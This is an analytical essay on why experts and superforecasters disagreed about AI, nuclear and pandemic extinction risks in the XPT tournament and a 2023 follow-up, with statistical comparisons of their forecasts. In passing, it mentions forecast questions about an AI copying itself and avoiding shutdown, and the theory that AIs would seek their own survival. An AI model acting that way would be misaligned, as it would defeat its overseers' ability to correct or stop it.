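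The institute's researchers think specialists and superforecasters disagree more about AI than about the other risks. Karger and colleagues write that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, "especially" about the long-run threats from AI, and Rosenberg and colleagues call the effect "much more pronounced" there. But whether the gap over AI is wider depends on how it is measured, and general pessimism could also produce a wider gap where evidence is scarce. Direct evidence of an AI-specific cause would therefore strengthen the case for one.

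### The follow-up study of 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for such causes in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The eleven sceptics came from the XPT, where they had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give estimates above 10%. To find these worried participants, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

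The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is a little broader than the XPT's definition of extinction and much narrower than its definition of catastrophe.

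The two sides argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. The sceptics read background material that the foundation's staff recommended, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, and the organisers asked them to summarise each other's views.

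By the end, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators had begun to pay attention.

The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the size of this gap can't be compared with the gaps in the XPT. The study is more useful for understanding why the groups disagreed. Both groups summarised each other's arguments well, which Rosenberg and colleagues treat as moderate evidence that the disagreement didn't come from misunderstanding. The good summaries also count against a simple version of the technical-knowledge explanation, in which superforecasters would change their minds once someone explained the arguments to them. However, these sceptics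 had already taken part in one tournament without being persuaded, and other superforecasters might be easier to persuade.

The study also tested whether people disagreed about the long run because they expected different things in the next few years. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change people's minds, and turned the most promising into forecasts. The method measures how far people's estimates would move, on average, once they learned the answer. For example, someone might put AI catastrophe at 25% and see a 20% chance of a reassuring development by 2030. Their estimate would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures must average to the original 25%, and they do.

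The same calculation can show whether an answer would bring two people's forecasts closer together. One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of a sceptic and a worried participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

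The figure is for a single question, so it does not show that expectations for 2030 explain only a twentieth of the disagreement. Several answers together might explain more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would settle much between them. Still, near-term economic effects and progress on many AI abilities, which people often argue about, turned out to be poor candidates for settling the disagreement.

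Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. So by 2023 these sceptics did not think AI was all hype. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

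The two groups' estimates were also much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The sceptics put the total probability at 30% and the worried group at 40%. If the worried group were simply more pessimistic by temperament, the gap would probably be larger. They seem instead to have expected the same sort of trouble much sooner, which is a disagreement about AI. This is probably the study's best evidence for an AI-specific explanation.

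Some of the other disagreements could apply to almost any catastrophe. The groups differed over whether society would respond adequately and whether it would remain difficult to kill everyone. XPT participants had also made the second point about nuclear war, arguing that people in the Arctic or on remote Pacific islands would survive. But disagreement about a few survivors can't explain most of the gap over AI. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were still 1% and 32%.

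The sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly. This assumption isn't specific to AI, but it should lower their estimates for AI more than for nuclear war, because nuclear weapons already exist and an AI able to destroy humanity does not. The worried group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, when more intelligent humans arrived. That comparison has no obvious bearing on nuclear war or disease. A gap over AI could therefore come partly from a general habit of thought and partly from that habit's stronger effect on forecasts about an unfamiliar technology.

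The worried group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this counts as a difference in worldview only if the group reasons the same way about other subjects. If they do it only for AI, it may be special pleading. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to give a longer argument than someone who can point to the historical record. The institute lists as open questions whether this difference would persist in other debates and whether a similar project on another topic would have similar results. Without such a project, it is hard to say how much of what Rosenberg and colleagues found is specific to AI.

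There was also some evidence of shared belief within each group. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was probably not just conformity, since peers whom participants trust would only change their minds if something surprising had happened. Either way, the estimates within each group are less independent than they look.

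### Familiarity with arguments about AI safety

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts and compared them with one another. Of the 1,090 people emailed, 111 responded, most of them academic researchers. The respondents least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety researchers. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. In the survey's table, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, which is too low to fit the table.

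Field also asked whether people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average answer was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. Those who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and that people could always switch them off. These beliefs are specific to AI, and general pessimism would not obviously produce them.

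Knowledge may make people worry, but worry may equally lead them to read about safety. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning, so technical knowledge as such doesn't seem to be the cause. They had a particular literature in common, which shared belief would explain at least as well as knowledge would. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied. Safety researchers made up about 9% of those who did, and most of these researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

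The sceptics in the 2023 study read this kind of material and could explain the arguments, yet their median estimate barely moved. Familiarity with the arguments may be necessary for a high estimate, but it is clearly not enough.

### Whether fear of AI raises the other estimates

The nuclear and biological gaps may not be independent of the gap over AI. An expert who fears AI may include the wars it could start and the diseases it could release when estimating nuclear and biological risks, and so give higher estimates for those too. The same disagreement about AI would then produce the gaps in all three fields.

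This worry is reasonable, since XPT teams listed the effect of transformative AI among their uncertainties about nuclear risk. The experts' higher overall estimates for biological risk are a little puzzling, because Williams reports that the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for laboratory escapes and biological weapons. The experts may have had in mind a route that the specific questions left out, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen. Or one or both groups may have failed to connect their overall estimates with their estimates for each route.

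Risks that AI can hardly affect provide a test of the objection. Nuclear catastrophe by 2030 is one, because the deadline was only eight years away in 2022. The median expert at the time did not expect an AI to win a mathematics medal before 2030, so few experts can have given much weight to an AI starting a nuclear war by then. However, a fault in an automated warning system could start one without a very capable AI. Natural pathogens are another good case, even over long periods. Someone who expects powerful AI might give a lower estimate for natural disease, since AI could speed up vaccine development.

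The table gives the XPT medians. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute. The pathogen questions are about a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years, a much lower threshold than the one for catastrophe.

| Event | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2030 | 0.5% | 1% | 2.0 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2050 | 1.83% | 3.4% | 1.9 |
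| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Natural pathogen by 2030 | 0.5% | 1% | 2.0 |
| Natural pathogen by 2100 | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2.2 |

The experts' estimates are about double the superforecasters' in every row, so the ratio stays about the same as the deadline moves later. If fear of AI had produced the nuclear gap, the ratio should be close to one for 2030 and grow with later deadlines. For nuclear extinction, the ratio shrinks from twenty for 2030 (0.02% against 0.001%) to about seven for 2100, although such tiny probabilities are unreliable.

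The comparison between natural and engineered pathogens supports the same conclusion. AI could help people engineer a virus, so fear of AI should make the gap between experts and superforecasters wider for engineered pathogens. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk* reports a gap of more than twofold for both kinds, only slightly greater for engineered ones.

The natural-pathogen estimates also suggest that experts and superforecasters can disagree for reasons unrelated to AI. Teams most often put the historical rate of such epidemics at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would imply a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Both groups' medians are far below this. Many participants argued that vaccines, antibiotics and better general health had reduced the danger, and the superforecasters' lower median implies that they expected a larger reduction than the experts did.

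None of these figures is precise. Thirteen nuclear experts answered the question for 2030, and people often choose round numbers like 0.5% and 1%, so a few different answers could have removed the gap or doubled it. But the objection holds only if AI accounts for all of the nuclear and biological gaps, and the figures give no sign that it does. The objection remains more plausible for extinction by pathogens, where the experts gave no written reasons. A later study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, shows how much AI can affect biological forecasts. If large language models gained certain abilities, the estimated risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. Yet the study's experts and superforecasters did not expect these abilities until at least 2030. That date was too late, but only what forecasters believed matters here.

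The steady nuclear ratio also differs from what Karger and colleagues found among the participants most worried about AI, whose forecasts were extreme only for the long run. The comparison is loose because the nuclear ratio covers all the nuclear experts, not just the most worried. Still, a constant level of general pessimism would fit the nuclear estimates quite well, but it would not by itself explain why the disagreement over AI depends so much on the date.

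## The view that recruitment, not expertise, produces the gaps

Recruitment could explain the steady twofold difference over both nuclear war and natural disease more simply than temperament or knowledge. The organisers found many of their experts, whatever the field, through the same few channels, and people in those channels may already have been unusually worried about threats to humanity. If so, this selection raised the expert median for every risk, and a tournament with other nuclear or biological specialists might have produced smaller gaps or none.

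### How the organisers found their experts

The most important recruitment channel here is effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them have concluded that preventing human extinction is among the most important things anyone can do. Before the tournament, the organisers posted an invitation on the movement's online forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which asked anyone interested to answer some questions about their views on existential risk. Someone who thinks the subject is fanciful has little reason to fill in such a form. Sorting the applicants by their publications and work history would not have made up for the sceptics who never applied.

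About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter who posts as titotal suggests that this difference could have systematically shifted the experts' opinions. Titotal applies the 42% to domain experts, but in the institute's full report the figure covers all 80 experts, so the share may differ considerably between nuclear and AI experts. According to the same report, 44% of the experts but only 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk.

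The 42% of experts who had been to a meetup could have moved the experts' median a long way. In the extreme case, if all of them gave higher estimates than every expert who hadn't been, the median of the whole group would be at the 86th percentile of the experts who hadn't been (0.50 ÷ 0.58). For the superforecasters, the same assumption moves the median only to the 55th percentile. But if people who go to meetups have the same views as their colleagues, their presence makes no difference to the median. Going to one meetup is also weak evidence of what someone believes. Comparing the forecasts of those who had attended with those of everyone else, separately in each field, would show how much the attendees moved the median.

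The institute has been fairly open about this problem in biorisk. Williams writes that even the full group of biorisk experts is unlikely to represent the field, because the organisers wanted some people with an interest in existential risk. Replying to a reader's comment on that write-up, the institute's team said it would expect these experts to be more worried about catastrophe than people attending the Global Health Security Conference, but that it was unclear what a representative sample would be drawn from. Nobody keeps a register of biorisk experts, and an organiser who avoided existential-risk circles would still have to choose between virologists, epidemiologists and people who work on biological weapons policy.

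Dropout might have made the selection worse, since only seven of the fourteen biorisk experts answered the second survey and the least worried may have lost interest. But the experts' estimate of extinction by engineered pathogens rose slightly between the two surveys, and Williams reports that it also rose among those who answered both. The seven who stayed must therefore have started a little below their final 1%, as the original fourteen did. With so few people this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the estimate was already high before anyone dropped out.

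Another reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that joining the tournament was more unusual for an expert than for a superforecaster. Superforecasters already spend their spare time on tournaments. A professor or policy analyst who gives up four months to forecast catastrophes is probably more open to unusual ideas than most of the profession, and may be readier to accept arguments for high risks. This selection could occur even if the organisers had never contacted an existential-risk organisation.

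### Specialists compared with other experts

The XPT allows a fairly direct test, because its experts forecast risks both inside and outside their own fields. If knowledge of nuclear weapons makes people expect a nuclear catastrophe, nuclear experts should give higher estimates than experts on AI, disease or climate. If recruitment is responsible, all the experts should give similar estimates, and these should be higher than the superforecasters' estimates.

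The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for nuclear risk. Non-domain experts specialise in another specific risk, and the institute counts general existential-risk experts separately. Its public survey covered college graduates.

| Nuclear outcome | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | Non-domain experts | General existential-risk experts | College graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
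| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.5% | 1% | 1.4% | 1% | 4% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1.83% | 3.4% | 4% | 3.08% | 6% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 8% | 8% | 7.24% | 10% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 1% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.071% | 0.17% | 1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.19% | 0.7% | 2% |

Nuclear experts and non-domain experts both put the probability of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%. For the two earlier dates, the nuclear experts' estimates are slightly lower. So the nuclear experts' knowledge doesn't seem to raise their estimates, and whatever makes them differ from the superforecasters also applies to experts on AI, biorisk and climate.

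The results for a much smaller event are similar. Nuclear experts gave a 4.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, close to the superforecasters' 4%. Non-domain experts gave 6% and general existential-risk experts 9%. But only 21 experts answered, four of them nuclear experts, so the order could easily be due to chance.

For extinction, specialism does seem to matter. The ratio between nuclear experts and superforecasters splits into two parts:

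nuclear experts ÷ superforecasters = (non-domain experts ÷ superforecasters) × (nuclear experts ÷ non-domain experts).

For extinction by 2100, the nuclear experts' median is 7.4 times the superforecasters'. The non-domain experts' median is 2.6 times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' is about 2.9 times the non-domain experts'. On this multiplicative measure, recruitment could account for about half of the gap, and the rest must come from something specific to nuclear experts. For catastrophe by 2100, both expert groups' medians are twice the superforecasters', so recruitment could account for the whole gap.

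General existential-risk experts gave higher estimates of nuclear extinction than nuclear experts did for all three dates. This fits the sample explanation well, since nobody in the tournament had a stronger professional interest in extinction. However, they may also know more about extinction. Nuclear experts mostly study how wars start and how to prevent them, and few spend much time on whether scattered survivors could grow food after one. Someone who studies that question for every kind of disaster might judge it better. The general existential-risk experts also gave the lowest expert estimate of nuclear catastrophe by 2100, so they were not more alarmed about every nuclear risk.

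For AI, most of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters also appears among experts from other fields. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) compares the XPT medians for extinction by AI before 2100, which were 3% for AI experts, 2% for experts from other fields and 0.38% for superforecasters. The AI experts' median was 7.9 times the superforecasters', but the median for experts from other fields was already 5.3 times as high. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI experts give high estimates because they know how the technology works.

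Even if recruitment explains why the XPT found a wide gap on AI, the gap may still reflect beliefs about AI. Such beliefs circulate in the effective altruism movement, and a biorisk expert recruited there may have picked them up. In that case the recruits would share a set of beliefs about AI rather than a fear of catastrophe in general. The recruitment explanation is compatible with either possibility.

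The same comparison is much harder to make for pathogens. Williams writes that every group of experts thought biological risks less likely to cause extinction than nuclear weapons or AI, but this ranking is weak evidence because it doesn't match the published medians for domain experts, who gave 1.01% for pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear weapons. If the ranking is right for non-domain experts, their median for pathogens must be below their 0.19% for nuclear weapons, and so less than a fifth of the biorisk experts' 1.01%. Biorisk would then be the field where specialists' estimates are furthest above those of other experts.

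### What could mislead the comparison

If the thirteen nuclear experts were a random draw from the profession, the interval between their third-lowest and third-highest answers would contain the profession's median about 98% of the time. That interval can be very wide when people's answers differ by factors of ten or more. The match at 8% is therefore compatible with nuclear knowledge moving estimates a fair amount in either direction. The thirteen were not a random draw, so the real uncertainty is greater.

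The final medians also come after months of discussion in mixed teams, where an AI expert could hear a nuclear expert's reasons and adopt a similar figure. If this happened often, specialist knowledge would have raised other experts' estimates too, and the comparison would not show its effect. Superforecasters later heard many of the same reasons and hardly changed their forecasts, but experts may defer to each other more readily than superforecasters defer to experts. The forecasts that participants made alone in the first stage would be a better test.

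At least half of the 45 non-domain experts who answered on nuclear risk must have worked on AI. Mandel counts 32 AI experts among the 80, and apart from the nuclear and general existential-risk experts, the only others were about 20 people from biorisk and climate. If the AI experts expected AI to start nuclear wars, the non-domain median would be high for a reason unrelated to recruitment.

That could matter for 2100 but not much for 2030. According to Hadshar, the AI experts' median for an AI catastrophe of any kind by 2030 was 0.35%. Even if every such catastrophe were a nuclear war, subtracting 0.35% from the non-domain experts' 1.4% would leave roughly 1%, about twice the superforecasters' figure. Medians can't strictly be subtracted, but the result gives an idea of how little AI can have contributed to the 2030 forecast.

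Answers also vary widely within each group. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* puts the fifth percentile of the annual risk of nuclear extinction, excluding forecasts of exactly zero, at about nine in a hundred million. Over the rest of the century that is 0.0007%, a hundredth of the superforecasters' median. Mandel notes that estimates of extinction by AI varied more among AI experts than among other experts or superforecasters. This fits poorly with the idea that the AI experts were recruited from one like-minded circle, although a group with higher estimates has more room to differ in percentage points.

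Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* allows a rough estimate of how many sceptical experts the organisers would have had to miss for recruitment alone to explain the gap. It compares forecasts of the probability that, by 2100, a genetically engineered pandemic will kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The biorisk experts' median of 10.25% is at about the 90th percentile of the superforecasters' answers, and the superforecasters' median of 4% lies between the 14th and 21st percentiles of the experts' answers. There were 14 experts, so 4% falls between their second and third lowest answers. To bring the experts' median down to 4%, the organisers would have had to find eight to ten more experts, all with estimates below 4%. This is a lot to add to a group of 14, but it isn't absurd for a field from which they mostly reached people interested in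 existential risk.

The most serious difficulty with this view is that general pessimism among experts would produce much the same estimates as selective recruitment. If worried people choose careers in nuclear policy, virology and AI safety, experts from all these fields will give high estimates of nuclear war however the organisers find them. Nuclear experts and other experts gave equal median estimates for nuclear catastrophe, which is evidence against explanations specific to one field. If vivid memories of false alarms or a professional interest in exaggerating the danger raised nuclear experts' estimates, those estimates should be higher than other experts'. Only studies that recruit experts in other ways can show whether people in these professions are generally worried or only those who signed up.

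### Whether recruitment raised every estimate

A single selection effect would most naturally raise all the experts' estimates, but some of the biorisk experts' estimates were lower than the superforecasters'. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk* gives the experts' median for a catastrophe from natural pathogens as 0.85%, against 1% for the superforecasters. For engineered pathogens, the experts' median was higher, at 3% against 0.8%. The experts also expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes by 2050. They expected more biological attacks killing at least 1,000 people (3.4 against 2), but their median for attacks killing at least 100,000 was zero, while the superforecasters' medians were small but above zero.

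A defender of the sample explanation can reply that people who read about existential risk come to fear particular risks. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* is a good place to check this, because some experts cited it as the basis for their forecasts. The table compares Ord's estimates, as Hadshar lists them, with the XPT medians for extinction. Ord's estimates run to 2120 and cover any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, so they should be somewhat higher than estimates of extinction by 2100.

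| Cause | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The experts' estimates for engineered pathogens and AI are about a third of Ord's and far higher than the superforecasters'. Their estimate for natural pathogens is the same as his. A shared literature could explain this pattern quite well, including the huge gap over engineered pathogens, but not the nuclear gap. Nuclear experts put the risk of extinction at more than five times Ord's figure, even though his definition is broader, so they can't have got their estimate from his book. They either had other reasons or drew on other writing about nuclear winter.

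A related possibility is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Participants received a list of earlier predictions about AI, mostly around 5%, and titotal suggests that the experts stuck to them while the superforecasters felt freer to depart from them. Since everyone saw the same list, anchoring alone doesn't explain why the groups responded differently. Recruitment could explain it, because people from existential-risk circles are more likely to know and trust those who made the predictions.

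### The public survey

The graduates' estimates are the highest in every row of the nuclear table, and the superforecasters' are the lowest. For extinction by AI, Mandel gives the graduates' median as 2%, the same as for experts from outside AI. These figures suggest the superforecasters may be the unusual group. They were also selected, for accuracy on short-term questions. If that selection favours people who expect little to change, almost any group of experts would look pessimistic compared with them, and recruiting different experts would not close the gaps.

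The figures for catastrophe support this idea better than those for extinction. The graduates' 10% for nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is close to the 8% from both nuclear and non-domain experts, and about two and a half times the superforecasters' 4%. Their extinction figures look more like a way of saying "unlikely". They gave 1% for nuclear extinction by both 2030 and 2050, as though 1% were the lowest figure they would consider. They also gave nuclear weapons and AI the same 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, whereas experts and superforecasters both rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so.

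The public's estimates of extinction risk also fell by several orders of magnitude when the institute changed the wording. If new wording lowered the experts' estimates, even by a much smaller factor, and lowered the superforecasters' less, the extinction gaps would shrink without anyone changing their mind about the danger.

When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the resolved questions, the public did far worse than both the experts and the superforecasters in the tournament, so agreement with the public is not a sign of accuracy either. The experts matched the superforecasters on those questions. However recruitment affected the experts' long-run estimates, it did not select people who forecast the near future badly.

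## How much of the AI gap is left after allowing for the other gaps

If a shared cause made the XPT's experts rate every catastrophe as likelier than superforecasters did, the gap over nuclear weapons roughly indicates how strong it was. Subtracting that gap from the gap over AI leaves the part that still needs explaining. The subtraction is the same whether the cause is temperament, professional habit or recruitment. It uses the Forecasting Research Institute's published medians but is not one of the institute's findings.

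### Subtracting the nuclear gap from the AI gap

An odds ratio is one group's odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), divided by the other's. The nuclear experts gave catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 8%, or odds of 0.087, and the superforecasters gave it 4%, or odds of 0.042. The odds ratio is therefore 2.09, and its natural logarithm, the log odds ratio, is 0.74.

As before, the gap over AI on this scale is the sum of a general part, which the experts would show on any risk, and an AI remainder. Nobody can observe the general part directly, so the gap on another risk has to stand in for it. Hadshar reports median forecasts for AI catastrophe of 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters, which give a log odds ratio of 1.84. The nuclear gap is 0.74, or 40% of this. Subtracting it leaves 1.10, equivalent to tripling the odds, so a good deal of the disagreement over AI remains.

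If the nuclear experts had differed from the superforecasters as much as the AI experts did, they would have put the chance of nuclear catastrophe at 21% instead of 8%.

The same subtraction gives a very different answer for extinction. The table shows each gap for both outcomes, in percentage points and in odds. The last two columns give the other risk's gap as a share of the AI gap.

| Outcome by 2100 | Percentage points | Odds ratio | Log odds ratio | Share of AI gap (points) | Share of AI gap (log odds) |
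|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4.00 | 2.09 | 0.74 | 41% | 40% |
| AI catastrophe | 9.87 | 6.27 | 1.84 | | |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.48 | 7.47 | 2.01 | 18% | 96% |
| Extinction by pathogens | 1.00 | 85.0 | 4.44 | 38% | 212% |
| AI extinction | 2.62 | 8.11 | 2.09 | | |

In log odds, the nuclear gap over extinction is 96% of the AI gap, so allowing for it leaves almost none of the AI gap unexplained. The pathogen gap is more than twice the AI gap, but it is probably a poor measure of general pessimism, because it rests on seven experts who never had to defend their answers. If it were a good measure, something about AI would have to have cut the AI experts' odds to about a tenth of what general pessimism would have produced.

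If nuclear experts had reasons specific to their field for giving high estimates, the nuclear gap exaggerates the general difference between experts and superforecasters. It could also understate that difference, because almost eighty years of experience with nuclear weapons may have kept the two groups' estimates closer together than they would be on an unfamiliar risk.

### Whether the largest disagreement is about AI

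When it announced the results, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI "in percentage point terms". This is true for both catastrophe and extinction. In log odds, AI still has the widest gap for catastrophe, but its gap for extinction is level with the one for nuclear weapons and much smaller than the one for pathogens.

Percentage points are the natural scale for decisions. An XPT catastrophe kills at least 800 million people, so the 9.87-point gap over AI is a disagreement about at least 79 million expected deaths, compared with 32 million for nuclear weapons. Gaps in percentage points can also be added, at least roughly, when the probabilities are small. The AI, nuclear and biological gaps total 15.9 points for catastrophe and 4.1 points for extinction. (The biological figures are sums of the separate medians for engineered and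 natural pathogens.) AI contributes 62% of the catastrophe total and 64% of the extinction total, so on this scale it separates the two groups' overall outlooks more than the other risks do.

The size of a gap in percentage points depends heavily on how likely the event was to begin with. If general pessimism doubles the odds a person gives to every risk, a probability of 0.01% rises by 0.01 points and a probability of 20% rises by 13 points. General pessimism alone would then produce the widest gap over whichever risk people already thought most likely, which would look like a special disagreement about that risk.

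Log odds avoid this problem. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. The log odds ratio therefore measures how much evidence it would take to move one group to the other's forecast, wherever the two groups start. Its weakness is that it magnifies differences between tiny probabilities. Someone who wavers between 0.01% and 0.001% moves by only 0.009 percentage points but by 2.3 in log odds, which is more than the whole gap between the groups on extinction from AI.

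Log odds are in principle the better scale for testing whether the gaps share a cause. The choice of scale hardly matters for catastrophe, because the superforecasters' medians for nuclear weapons and AI were similar. For extinction, those medians differed by a factor of five, so the nuclear gap is either 18% or 96% of the AI gap, depending on the scale. This is another reason to rely more on the catastrophe figures.

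### Other ways to estimate the general part

The best way to measure how much of the AI gap reflects AI experts' worry about risks in general would be to use their own forecasts for other risks. The nearest published figures are the Forecasting Research Institute's median nuclear forecasts from experts in other fields, at least half of whom must have been AI experts. This group gave 8% for catastrophe, the same as the nuclear experts, but only 0.19% for extinction. With these figures, the nuclear gap as a share of the AI gap stays at 40% for catastrophe but falls from 96% to 45% for extinction.

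The calculation is probably most useful with the nuclear specialists left out. The nuclear and AI gaps over extinction then no longer match almost perfectly, and the results for the two outcomes are similar, with somewhat less than half of the AI gap being general rather than specific to AI. The general share could be even smaller, because some AI experts may have raised their nuclear estimates out of fear that AI would start a war.

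For biological risks, the gap between experts and superforecasters is a somewhat larger share of the gap over AI catastrophe. Clancy lists both groups' median forecasts for a milder outcome, a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The log odds ratio between those medians is 1.01 for engineered pathogens and 0.86 for natural ones, or 55% and 47% of the AI gap.

The survey results on biological catastrophe vary widely between engineered and natural pathogens. The gap over engineered pathogens was 73% of the AI gap. For natural pathogens the share was slightly negative, because the experts' median was below the superforecasters'. Adding the two together gives 43%, which is close to the nuclear figure, but with seven experts the similarity may well be chance.

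The shares also rise with later forecast dates. For catastrophe, the nuclear gap is 20% of the AI gap in forecasts for 2030, 32% for 2050 and 40% for 2100. For extinction, the shares are 57%, 69% and 96%. The AI gap is widest in the near-term forecasts because the superforecasters' estimates were close to zero, so an allowance based on nuclear weapons explains less of it. Anyone who accepts the 96% would still have to explain why it applies only to the forecasts for 2100.

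Hadshar also gives separate AI medians for the fifth of each group who best predicted other participants' forecasts. Among these people, the gap over AI catastrophe shrinks to 3% for the experts against 1.82% for the superforecasters, an odds ratio of 1.7. That is smaller than the nuclear gap between the full groups, but it doesn't show that the AI gap disappears among these participants after allowing for the nuclear gap. They gave lower estimates for every risk, so their nuclear gap may have shrunk too, and only five of them were AI experts.

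### How uncertain the shares are

All these percentages look more precise than they are. If people's estimates are roughly normally distributed in log-odds with standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the median of *n* people is about

1.25*s*/√*n*.

The answers on engineered pandemics give some idea of *s*. The superforecasters' median of 4% fell at about the 17th percentile of the biorisk experts' answers, whose median was 10.25%. That implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 among the biorisk experts. If the thirteen nuclear experts disagreed as much as the biorisk experts did, the standard error of their median would be 0.37, and the 95% interval for the nuclear catastrophe gap would run from roughly zero to 1.47. The nuclear gap could then be anywhere from zero to 80% of the AI gap, even if the other three medians were known exactly.

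The AI remainder for catastrophe is a little more robust to sampling error. Allowing for that error in all four medians, and assuming that the AI experts were no more divided than the biorisk experts, the interval for the remainder runs from about 0.2 to 2.0, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by between 1.2 and 7.6. So there is probably some remainder, but its size is very uncertain.

The AI experts may have been more divided than that. Apart from two very low answers, their estimates of extinction by 2100 are spread fairly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty. That implies a standard deviation of about 2. If their catastrophe estimates were equally spread out, the interval for the remainder would just include zero.

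For extinction, the superforecasters' answers provide another way to estimate a rough interval. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the 95% confidence interval for their median on total extinction risk had an upper end only twice the lower end. Such intervals widen as the group gets smaller. For thirteen people whose answers were as scattered as those of the 88 superforecasters, the upper end would be about six times the lower end, because 2 raised to the power √(88/13) is 6.1.

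For the nuclear experts, this means their median of 0.55% could have been anywhere from 0.22% to 1.35%. The nuclear gap over extinction would then be between about 53% and 140% of the AI gap.

### Whether a catastrophe happens and how far it goes

Two groups can disagree about extinction because they disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen, or because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is to finish humanity off. The probability of extinction splits accordingly:

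*P*(extinction) = *P*(catastrophe) × *P*(extinction given catastrophe).

This requires every extinction to count as a catastrophe too, which the XPT's definitions nearly guarantee. To fall from eight billion to 5,000 by 2100, the population would have to drop by 60% or more in at least one five-year period.

The ratio between the two groups' extinction estimates is therefore the ratio for catastrophe multiplied by the ratio for extinction given catastrophe. The table uses plain ratios instead of odds ratios because the formula multiplies probabilities. The pathogen rows use the survey medians from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk*.

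| Risk | Extinction given catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction given catastrophe: domain experts | Ratio for catastrophe | Ratio for extinction given catastrophe | Ratio for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1.9% | 6.9% | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| AI | 18% | 25% | 5.6 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.3% | 33% | 3.8 | 27 | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.18% | 1.2% | 0.85 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

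The nuclear and AI gaps over extinction are almost the same size, but on a logarithmic scale, disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is makes up 84% of the AI gap and 35% of the nuclear gap. AI experts thought a catastrophe nearly six times as likely as superforecasters did, but the two groups' medians imply similar chances that a catastrophe would end in extinction. Nuclear experts thought a catastrophe twice as likely as superforecasters did, and the two groups disagreed more about whether it would end in extinction, perhaps because of the disputes over nuclear winter.

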